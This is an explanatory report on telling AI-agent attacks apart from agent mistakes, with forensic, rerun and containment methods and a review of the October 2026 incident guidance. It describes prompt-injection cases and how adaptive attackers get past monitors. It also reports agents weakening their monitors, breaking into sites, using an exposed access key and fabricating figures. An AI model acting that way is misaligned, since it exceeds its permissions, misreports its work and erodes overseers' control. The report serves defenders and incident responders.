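| The credentials behind each call | Did the agent act, or did someone else use its account? |
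| Versions and settings of the model, tools and surrounding software | Had anything changed, and can a rerun reproduce the conditions? |
| Logs kept by the receiving systems | What took effect, whatever the agent's trace contains? |

Investigators need more than ordinary error logs to establish what caused an anomaly. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that a user has told to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment too early and then finds no other slot. Every tool call returns a success status, so investigators can find the mistake only by comparing the calls with the user's request.

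The receiving systems' logs are especially valuable because the agent doesn't write them. In their October guidance, the US agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs, reliable timestamps and a record of refused actions, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. Writing in TechRadar, a Mitiga co-founder objects that the guidance omits identity from the layers it lists for monitoring, meaning the accounts, grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

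Model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control part of the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop called for contracts that guarantee access to it.

Records can also expire before anyone knows they matter. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. With 90-day retention, the police would have had 18 days left to save their logs, and Australia would have had six. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

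Developers may delete their own copies of an agent's inputs and outputs sooner. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored them in 2025 for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases.

### The agent's own account

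An investigator can ask the agent why it did something, but needs to check the answer. A language model writes its answer afterwards from the text available to it, so it can give a plausible reason that played no part in the original decision. It can also repeat an attacker's explanation. The TechRadar article recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors.

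Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is usually better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model didn't write it to explain a known result. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to the action.

Investigators can still use both kinds of account to decide where to look. If the agent explains that a courier company has changed its email address, the investigator can find out where that information came from, who sent it and whether the agent read it before acting.

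### A customer file sent to an outside address

Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to email this month's delivery figures to the courier. That afternoon, a file of 4,000 customers' names and home addresses goes from the agent's account to an email address nobody recognises.

The investigators first compare the mail server's log with the agent's trace, since an email missing from a complete trace would suggest a stolen password. The email appears in both, so the agent sent it. They also confirm that the developer wrote the request herself. The agent's credential was valid, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions were authorised.

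Next, they search everything the agent read, including saved notes and tool descriptions, for instructions from outsiders. They find an email in which someone posing as the courier gives a new address and asks for the full customer file. This suggests an attack, but Yang and colleagues found that agents often read such text without obeying it. The address appears nowhere else in the trace, so the agent almost certainly took it from this email. That explains why the file went to that address, but not necessarily why the agent attached it.

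If the search had found nothing, how strongly that counted against an attack would have depended on how complete the records were. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of such incidents are attacks, and that a search of complete records finds the hostile text in 95% of attacks. If that search finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%. If the records are so patchy that a search finds the text in only 40% of attacks, the chance falls only to 13%, so finding nothing is weak evidence against an attack.

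The investigators then compare the action with the request. The developer asked for delivery figures, so the customer file was outside the task. If she had written "send the courier everything it needs", the wording could have been part of the cause.

Investigators can also look at what else happened around the time of the email. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ advises looking at what happened before and after an attempt to gain access. If the agent had also set up a rule to forward future emails to the same address, the rule would have helped an attacker without improving the delivery figures.

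### Rerunning the task

Wang, Li and colleagues propose a replay test for finding the cause of a failure. An investigator loads the recorded run, goes back to a saved point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. If the task now succeeds, they say, the investigator has isolated the cause with high confidence. A single replay does not justify high confidence, because they also acknowledge that identical inputs may not produce identical outputs, so the agent might have succeeded even without the change.

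The shop's investigators therefore repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system, with a fake mail server and the same model version, settings, files and saved notes. They run it 50 times with the suspicious email in the inbox and 50 times without it, and count the runs in which the agent sends the customer file to any outside address. Counting only files sent to the suspicious address would make the test unfair, because the agent wouldn't know that address without the email.

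The counts below are illustrative and don't come from a real investigation.

| Files sent with the email present | Files sent with the email removed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 50 | 4 of 50 | The email caused most of the disclosures |
| 29 of 50 | 27 of 50 | The agent often sends the file anyway |
| 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Too few disclosures to tell |

With counts of 31 and 4, the agent sent the file in 62% of runs with the email and 8% without it. About four of the 31 disclosures would have been expected anyway, so at least 27 depended on the email. In general, if *p*₁ is the rate with the suspect material and *p*₀ is the rate without it:

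*share of disclosures that depended on the material* ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here the minimum is (0.62 − 0.08) / 0.62, or about 87%. The observed rates could differ from the true ones by chance, and the 95% Wilson intervals run from 48% to 74% with the email and from 3% to 19% without it. If the true rates were at the bottom of the first interval and the top of the second, the minimum would fall to about 61%. The email would still be the likely cause of the original disclosure, but the investigators couldn't be certain, because the agent sometimes sends the file without it.

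Running each version only once would have been much less informative. Even if the true disclosure rates were 62% with the email and 8% without it, a single pair of runs would show disclosure only in the run with the email just 57% of the time. If the email had no effect and the agent sent the file in 30% of runs either way, the same pattern would appear 21% of the time.

Disclosure counts of 29 and 27 are compatible with anything from a 15-point decrease to a 23-point increase in the disclosure rate, so they don't prove that the email had no effect. With counts of 3 and 0, all three disclosures would fall in the same group about 24% of the time even if the email made no difference. More runs would reduce the uncertainty in both cases.

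However, extra runs can't correct a poor reconstruction. If the vendor has replaced the model or a website has changed, the test may measure a different agent in different conditions. The October guidance therefore recommends that organisations preserve model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A shop that rents its model depends on the vendor to preserve the weights.

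Software can help investigators decide which step to test. Wang, Pei and colleagues inserted one wrong decision into each of 72 runs, and their tool found the exact step every time. However, the workflows were short and artificial, and the test included no attacks. The researchers also report that language models get worse at finding the responsible step as traces get longer. In the shop, such a tool might correctly identify the step where the agent attached the file, but the investigators would still need to find out why.

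### When the cause is unknown during an incident

A specialist at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, argues that investigators often can't know the cause of an incident while it is under way. The October guidance excludes actions directed by an attacker from its definition of a control incident, but the specialist considers this distinction hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown at that stage. Investigators do know which identity was used, what it was permitted to do and what actions were logged, so the specialist says they should ask whose credentials were involved before asking why the incident happened. Lebanon24 summarises the argument from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer.

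BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this view, since its *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026) advertises software that controls agents' permissions before they act. The practical difficulty is real, though. Baker also told IT Brew that an attacker working through an agent might behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits, and investigators can't finish a hundred reruns while customer files are still leaving the company's systems.

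The shop can contain the incident without knowing its cause by pausing the agent, cancelling its credentials and blocking its outgoing email. These steps would stop the agent from sending more files, whether it was following a planted instruction or making its own mistake, and would lock out a thief using its password.

To contain an incident quickly, an agent's operator must already know what the agent can reach. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services. Lebanon24 describes a recent leak at OpenCode, where outsiders obtained access keys that users had stored with its hosted service. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had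 to request the cancellation. Saul (2026), who leads a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing every agent's credentials in advance and deciding which parts of the system can be isolated without stopping essential work.

Containment can do harm when nobody understands the problem. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may shut down whole systems unnecessarily if they can't see why an AI system acted as it did or how far the damage extends. Containment can also destroy evidence, for example if someone deletes the agent's temporary environment to stop it. The shop should first cut off access, then copy the environment before rebuilding it.

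The objection is therefore a good reason to delay naming a cause, but not to stop looking for one. NIST is considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A team that had to choose between the two categories in the first hour could easily choose wrongly. An early label can also affect who hears about an incident. A comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* says that OpenAI first classed one incident as misalignment rather than a security incident, and that the incident therefore became public only when researchers published their findings.

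### Several causes, or no clear cause

Some incidents have more than one cause. Suppose the agent attached the file in 29 of the shop's reruns with the false email and 27 without it, sending it to the false address when the email was present and to the real courier when it was absent. The agent would be sharing too much on its own, and the attacker would be changing who received the file. If the investigators recorded only "prompt injection", the agent's oversharing would go uncorrected, and if they recorded only "agent error", the false email would stay in the inbox. They should list the attachment and the change of address as separate findings, each with its own evidence.

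Investigators may know that an attack occurred without knowing why it worked. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues used public information to identify the hostile email and the failure to filter it, but they couldn't determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and details of Microsoft's defences to find out.

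If investigators can't tell from the evidence whether an anomaly was an attack or an accident, they should record the cause as undetermined. If they attributed every case without visible hostile text to the agent's error, they would miss attacks made through poisoned notes or altered tools. For example, they might report that an agent sent a file, that the developer hadn't asked it to, and that they can't rule out an outsider's influence because memory records are missing. If a vendor later supplies those records, the investigators can reopen the case without withdrawing an earlier verdict.

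## Why do accidents and attacks need different monitoring and response?

An attacker can keep changing an attack until it gets past a monitor, whereas an agent's mistakes mostly arise from its ordinary work, at a rate an operator can estimate. A monitor that catches most accidents may therefore give little protection against a determined attacker. The responses differ too, because blocking an intruder does not stop an agent from making its own mistakes.

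### Why an attacker needs only one success

Suppose an agent attempts 100 overeager deletions a year and a monitor misses 17% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier missed overeager actions in its launch test. About 17 deletions would go through, and halving the miss rate would roughly halve that number. This estimate holds as long as the model, tasks and tools stay much the same.

The same reasoning is misleading for attacks, since a single theft may give the attacker everything they wanted. If a monitor misses a share *m* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

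1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial data thefts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the miss rate would lower that chance to 44%, but doubling the attempts to 40 would raise it back to about 69%.

Real attempts are not independent. For example, 20 rewordings of one trick may all fail for the same reason. If the 20 attempts were instead five versions each of four tricks, and all versions of a trick succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be only 21%.

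Dependence can also favour the attacker. A miss rate of 5.7% could mean that the monitor always stops most kinds of attack but never stops a few. An attacker who tried different kinds at random would need about 18 attempts on average to find one that works, and could then use it every time. If the monitor is part of a product that anyone can buy, the attacker can search on their own copy, where the eventual victim won't see the failed attempts. Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which he said worked 80% of the time, shows how far one attack's success rate can exceed the miss rate measured in a fixed test.

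Attackers who adapt to a defence can often get past it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 comments that NIST received about agent security. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. The summary doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so readers can't use this figure to predict how a current agent would fare.

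Failed attempts can give the attacker away, which the 69% figure does not account for. If the operator permanently blocked the attacker after the first flag, the chance of success would fall back to 5.7%. Blocking after the third flag would limit it to 16%. An attacker who can return under another name avoids much of this effect.

An agent can sometimes search for gaps even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's agents did so in the Hugging Face incident when they were stuck on difficult tasks. The US agencies' October guidance advises operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", National Law Review reports. An operator should therefore not rely on the accident rate from easier work when a capable agent has a hard task and many retries.

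### Signals, tests and the owner of the alert

The causes call for different priorities, though many of the tools can be the same:

| | Unintended actions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signals to watch | Steps outside the request, new routes after a refusal, rising costs | Outside text that gives orders, altered tools, logins from unfamiliar computers |
| Useful test | Many runs of realistic work | Skilled testers who can change their approach |
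| Result to record | Harmful actions per task | Time and skill needed to get through |
| Main owner of the alert | The team that runs the agent | The security team |
| Typical cost of a false alarm | An interrupted task | Locked accounts or a blocked business partner |

Comparing the agent's steps with the user's request reveals most signs of an unintended action, but signs of an attack are more often in the material and accounts around the agent. Ordinary security monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss both. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop warned that such monitoring may not reveal prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions.

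Some signals can help detect both accidents and attacks. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task requires. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance suggests canaries for detecting agents that have gained access beyond their bounds. An intruder could set off the same decoy, so an alert is good evidence that something is wrong, but not of what caused it.

The shop could test for accidents by running its agent on copies of ordinary jobs. If the agent completed 3,000 independent jobs without a destructive mistake, the true rate of such mistakes on those kinds of jobs would probably be below 0.1%. The jobs should include obstacles that might lead an agent to take shortcuts, such as an expired password or a missing file, because success on easy jobs is weak evidence about hard ones.

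Clean runs give no such assurance about attacks. The shop also has to repeat its attack tests even when its own systems haven't changed, because attackers' methods improve. The monitor needs testing too. The US agencies advise operators to treat an agent's output as possibly containing an exploit aimed at the monitor. They also advise using AI systems as testers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

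The shop's developer is usually the best judge of whether a deletion was part of the job, and she can change the agent's instructions and permissions. A security analyst is more likely to recognise an intruder and to know which accounts to lock. A shop that rents its model can't retrain it, so it needs to report faults in the model to the company that developed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, expects model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory, while deployers isolate agents, limit their access and monitor them.

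The cost of a false alarm should influence how readily each team acts. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of real trouble is above *C*/*L*. If asking the developer about an action costs $2 of her time and could prevent a $2,000 mistake, it is worth asking when the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. If locking the shop's accounts overnight costs $2,000 and could prevent a $20,000 theft, it is worth doing when the chance of a theft is above 10%. If the theft could cost $200,000, the threshold falls to 1%.

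These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a shop might ask questions when it has only a weak suspicion and wait for better evidence before locking everyone out.

### One alarm, two repairs

Suppose the shop asks its agent to update one supplier's prices from a spreadsheet. At 3 a.m., a monitor reports that the agent has also set the prices of 300 other products to $1, and customers have begun ordering them. An attacker may have planted an instruction in the spreadsheet, or the agent may have filled gaps in the price list with a default value to make an error go away.

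In both cases, the shop first stops the agent, revokes its access and keeps the evidence. It has to revoke access separately because the agent's tokens (digital passes that software presents in place of a password) may still be valid after the agent stops, as TechRadar points out. The shop should also pause similar agents, which might be reading the same spreadsheet or making the same mistake.

The person on duty can shut the agent down without knowing the cause, but needs to know what the shutdown would interrupt. Saul advises organisations to prepare a decision tree for containment that includes the consequences of doing nothing. Pausing the price agent would leave some prices out of date for a few hours, while letting it run could lose money on every order. If an agent approved refunds or controlled the warehouse, the shop might need a manual process in place before switching it off.

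Staff then look for anything the agent left behind. TechRadar's list includes new app permissions, published software packages, automatic connections between services and notes for other agents. An agent can leave such things behind without an intruder's involvement, as in the British hacking exercise, where one agent left instructions that later agents found and used.

If the investigators find a planted instruction, they trace the spreadsheet to its sender and check whether someone forged the supplier's address or broke into its email account. They block that route, remove any false notes from the agent's memory and look for other agents that opened the file. They also warn the supplier, whose other customers may have received the same spreadsheet. They examine the $1 orders more closely too, because the attacker may be one of the buyers.

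If the agent made the change by itself, there is no attacker to block. The shop restores the old prices from a backup and decides whether to honour the orders, which are harder to cancel once customers have received confirmations. It then limits the agent's account to that supplier's products and requires a person's approval for any irreversible action. It also checks other agents that use the same model and settings, and sends the trace to the model's developer, who may have seen the same fault elsewhere.

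A wrong diagnosis would leave the actual cause in place. If the shop blamed the supplier for the agent's own mistake, the next incomplete spreadsheet could produce the same wrong prices. If it treated an attack as a mistake, the intruder might still be reading the supplier's email. Narrower permissions and an approval step reduce the damage from both causes, so the shop can introduce them during the investigation, but it should wait for evidence before cutting off the supplier.

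Before restarting the agent, the shop should replay the incident to check that the improved monitor catches it. After an accident, staff should replay it several times, because the agent may behave differently each time. After an attack, they should also try different wordings of the planted instruction, since an attacker could easily reword it.

### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA built their ten voluntary practices on existing methods for handling cybersecurity incidents. The practices fall into five stages:

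| Stage | Practices | Examples of what operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. | Limit agents to a list of approved network destinations, hold drills and use outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Define each agent's bounds and keep agents away from logs and monitors |
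| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down unwanted activity. | Save refused actions, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Rebuild from trusted copies and replay the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Give affected organisations timelines and transcripts |

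Much of this would work equally well for an attack, since a security team would also keep logs and revoke credentials after an ordinary break-in. Other parts deal specifically with a highly capable agent that acts against its operator's wishes. For example, the agencies want operators to watch for ways an agent could copy its own model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

They also want senior leaders to accept the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. One risk assessment can cover several runs. Operators should have a policy for shutting agents down when an agent misbehaves, when a monitor fails or when someone tampers with a monitor. In the shop, a broken monitor would then pause the agent even if nobody had seen the agent do anything wrong.

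During an investigation, people should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's model family should cross-check them, since a related model might share the agent's blind spots. Cross-checking matters less when investigators are tracing a stolen password through a server's log, because the log doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Recovery during training poses a problem that ordinary cybersecurity teams don't face. If a developer penalised a model only when a monitor caught it cheating, the model could learn to evade the monitor and keep cheating. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour that caused the incident nor makes later misconduct harder to detect.

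Reporting also differs. Operators should first make any legally required reports, including those to CISA. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authority and why, not just on which system it compromised.

National Law Review predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. More generally, Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, insurers and government buyers to use NIST standards. But a company that followed the practices closely would keep every prompt and reasoning trace, which may conflict with its duties to delete personal data.

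### Missing identity records and outside victims

The October practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. The list leaves out identity, as Mitiga's co-founder objected in TechRadar.

This omission matters most to companies that use an agent hosted by a vendor. The vendor may have the full trace, while the company has only its own records of which account logged in and what that account did. If the shop rented its price agent, its login records might be the only evidence it could examine before the vendor replied.

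The co-founder has a commercial interest, because Mitiga, a security company, could gain customers if more organisations followed this advice. The BeyondTrust specialist, whose employer also sells security products, took nearly the opposite view, considering identity the document's strongest part even though the document rarely uses the word, according to Lebanon24. The practices do cover limiting access and revoking credentials. The document also refers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The criticism is fair about the list of monitoring layers but too strong if it means that the agencies ignored identity.

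The complaint about outside victims is stronger. According to the co-founder, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in tests or training between July and October 2026. He estimates from his own tally that the true number is probably over 80, and writes that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the document was not written mainly for them.

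The agencies asked operators to notify affected parties, including organisations that an agent passed through on its way to another target. But a victim can't rely on this if the operator is slow to notice the problem or report it. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister rebuked OpenAI for its slow response after the Medicare case. The Mitiga co-founder suggests that companies put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors and make their security contacts easy to find. Easy-to-find contacts are more useful when the victim has no dealings with the operator, because no contract would cover them.

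### NIST's planned split

The current version of SP 800-61, NIST's main guidance on incident response, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the guidance is for cybersecurity incidents. That includes an attack on an AI system, but it may not include an agent that sets the wrong prices when no one has attacked it.

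MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part update. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a "possible" Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines. It also plans to examine how organisations should log AI activity, which could help with both parts. NIST (2026) had earlier recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring incidents after deployment.

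The split would group deliberate misuse with malfunction, as would the two categories that NIST staff proposed in May. It might also do little for small businesses. In their May slides, Raunak and Cihon said the planned work on misuse and malfunction would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so a shop that sold 300 products for $1 each would be a low priority.

A Part B is still worth writing. Japan AISI argues that existing incident frameworks don't adequately deal with AI behaviour that operators can't explain or control. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its current incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Without a suitable definition, a company with a detailed plan for stolen passwords might have no plan for an agent that misuses a valid password.

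### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) takes a more unified approach. Six agencies from five countries, including CISA and NSA, produced the guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May.

The agencies advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that agents run on ordinary hardware and networks, so many familiar protections still apply. They cover attacks and unintended behaviour in the same document and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

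One of the agencies' examples shows why a strict division can be awkward. A malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over them. The agencies list the case under behaviour risks, but a security team would also want to know what the insider was trying to hide. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a server running disables security updates because they require a restart, which makes the server easier to attack even though no attacker is involved.

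To limit the damage from both accidents and attacks, the agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain, and that high-stakes actions require human approval. Operators should also be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, and should keep agents in separate environments where they cannot write to the logs. More generally, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency gains until security practices for agents mature.

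### One approach or two?

One argument for a single approach is that some controls work whatever the cause. If the shop's price agent can change only one supplier's products, neither a planted instruction nor a mistaken repair can reset the rest. Logs that the agent can't alter help investigators in both cases. Reversibility helps less consistently, because a backup can restore deleted orders but can't undo the theft of addresses.

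Wallsten and Oh Lam report that many of the organisations that wrote to NIST wanted it to extend existing frameworks, which was the most common position. Microsoft agreed but also asked for new incident definitions. The two requests are compatible, because a company can use one framework for permissions and logs and still need a separate description of what counts as an agent failure. Several organisations also wanted at least one fixed check outside the model, so that safety didn't depend on the model refusing a bad instruction.

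A single approach also reduces the risk that each team leaves a problem to the other. Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 show a related gap in disclosure. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company followed its usual security procedure and disclosed the incident the next day. Its agents had earlier taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI considered this misalignment similar to cases it had already described and chose not to disclose it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

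OpenAI said that it had treated misalignment as a research question and lacked a clear standard for reporting it. How an incident was categorised therefore affected what outsiders learned, though there is no evidence that two teams each waited for the other. The security and misalignment categories also overlapped. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue and later traced it to misaligned ways of solving hard tasks.

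In September, OpenAI responded by creating a separate framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more cases under it. In one, a model looking up earnings figures for a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The key's owner would need to respond as they would to any stolen credential, and the user would need to know that the figures were false.

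OpenAI's framework prioritises new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria are sensible for research, but they could give low priority to a familiar fault that harms a new victim. A security procedure that starts with the people affected would be better in that case.

The case for treating accidents and attacks separately is strongest in testing and repair. A company can test its agents on ordinary work to learn how often they take shortcuts, and hire people to attack them to learn how vulnerable they are, but neither test reveals much about the other problem. Reporting may also need different incentives. According to slides shown at a NIST workshop, companies need records of accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but product liability makes collecting those records politically difficult. Protecting companies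 that report accidents might help, but it would not help catch attackers.

Accidents and attacks can share controls and a first response but still have separate tests and repairs. The shop could send every serious alarm to one person, who would remain responsible until someone had established the cause or recorded it as unknown. Security staff and the agent's developers could then each make their own repairs, with both involved if the causes were mixed. The decision to notify outsiders should depend on what happened to them, since DseWiki's operators had 15,000 edits to deal with however OpenAI categorised the incident.
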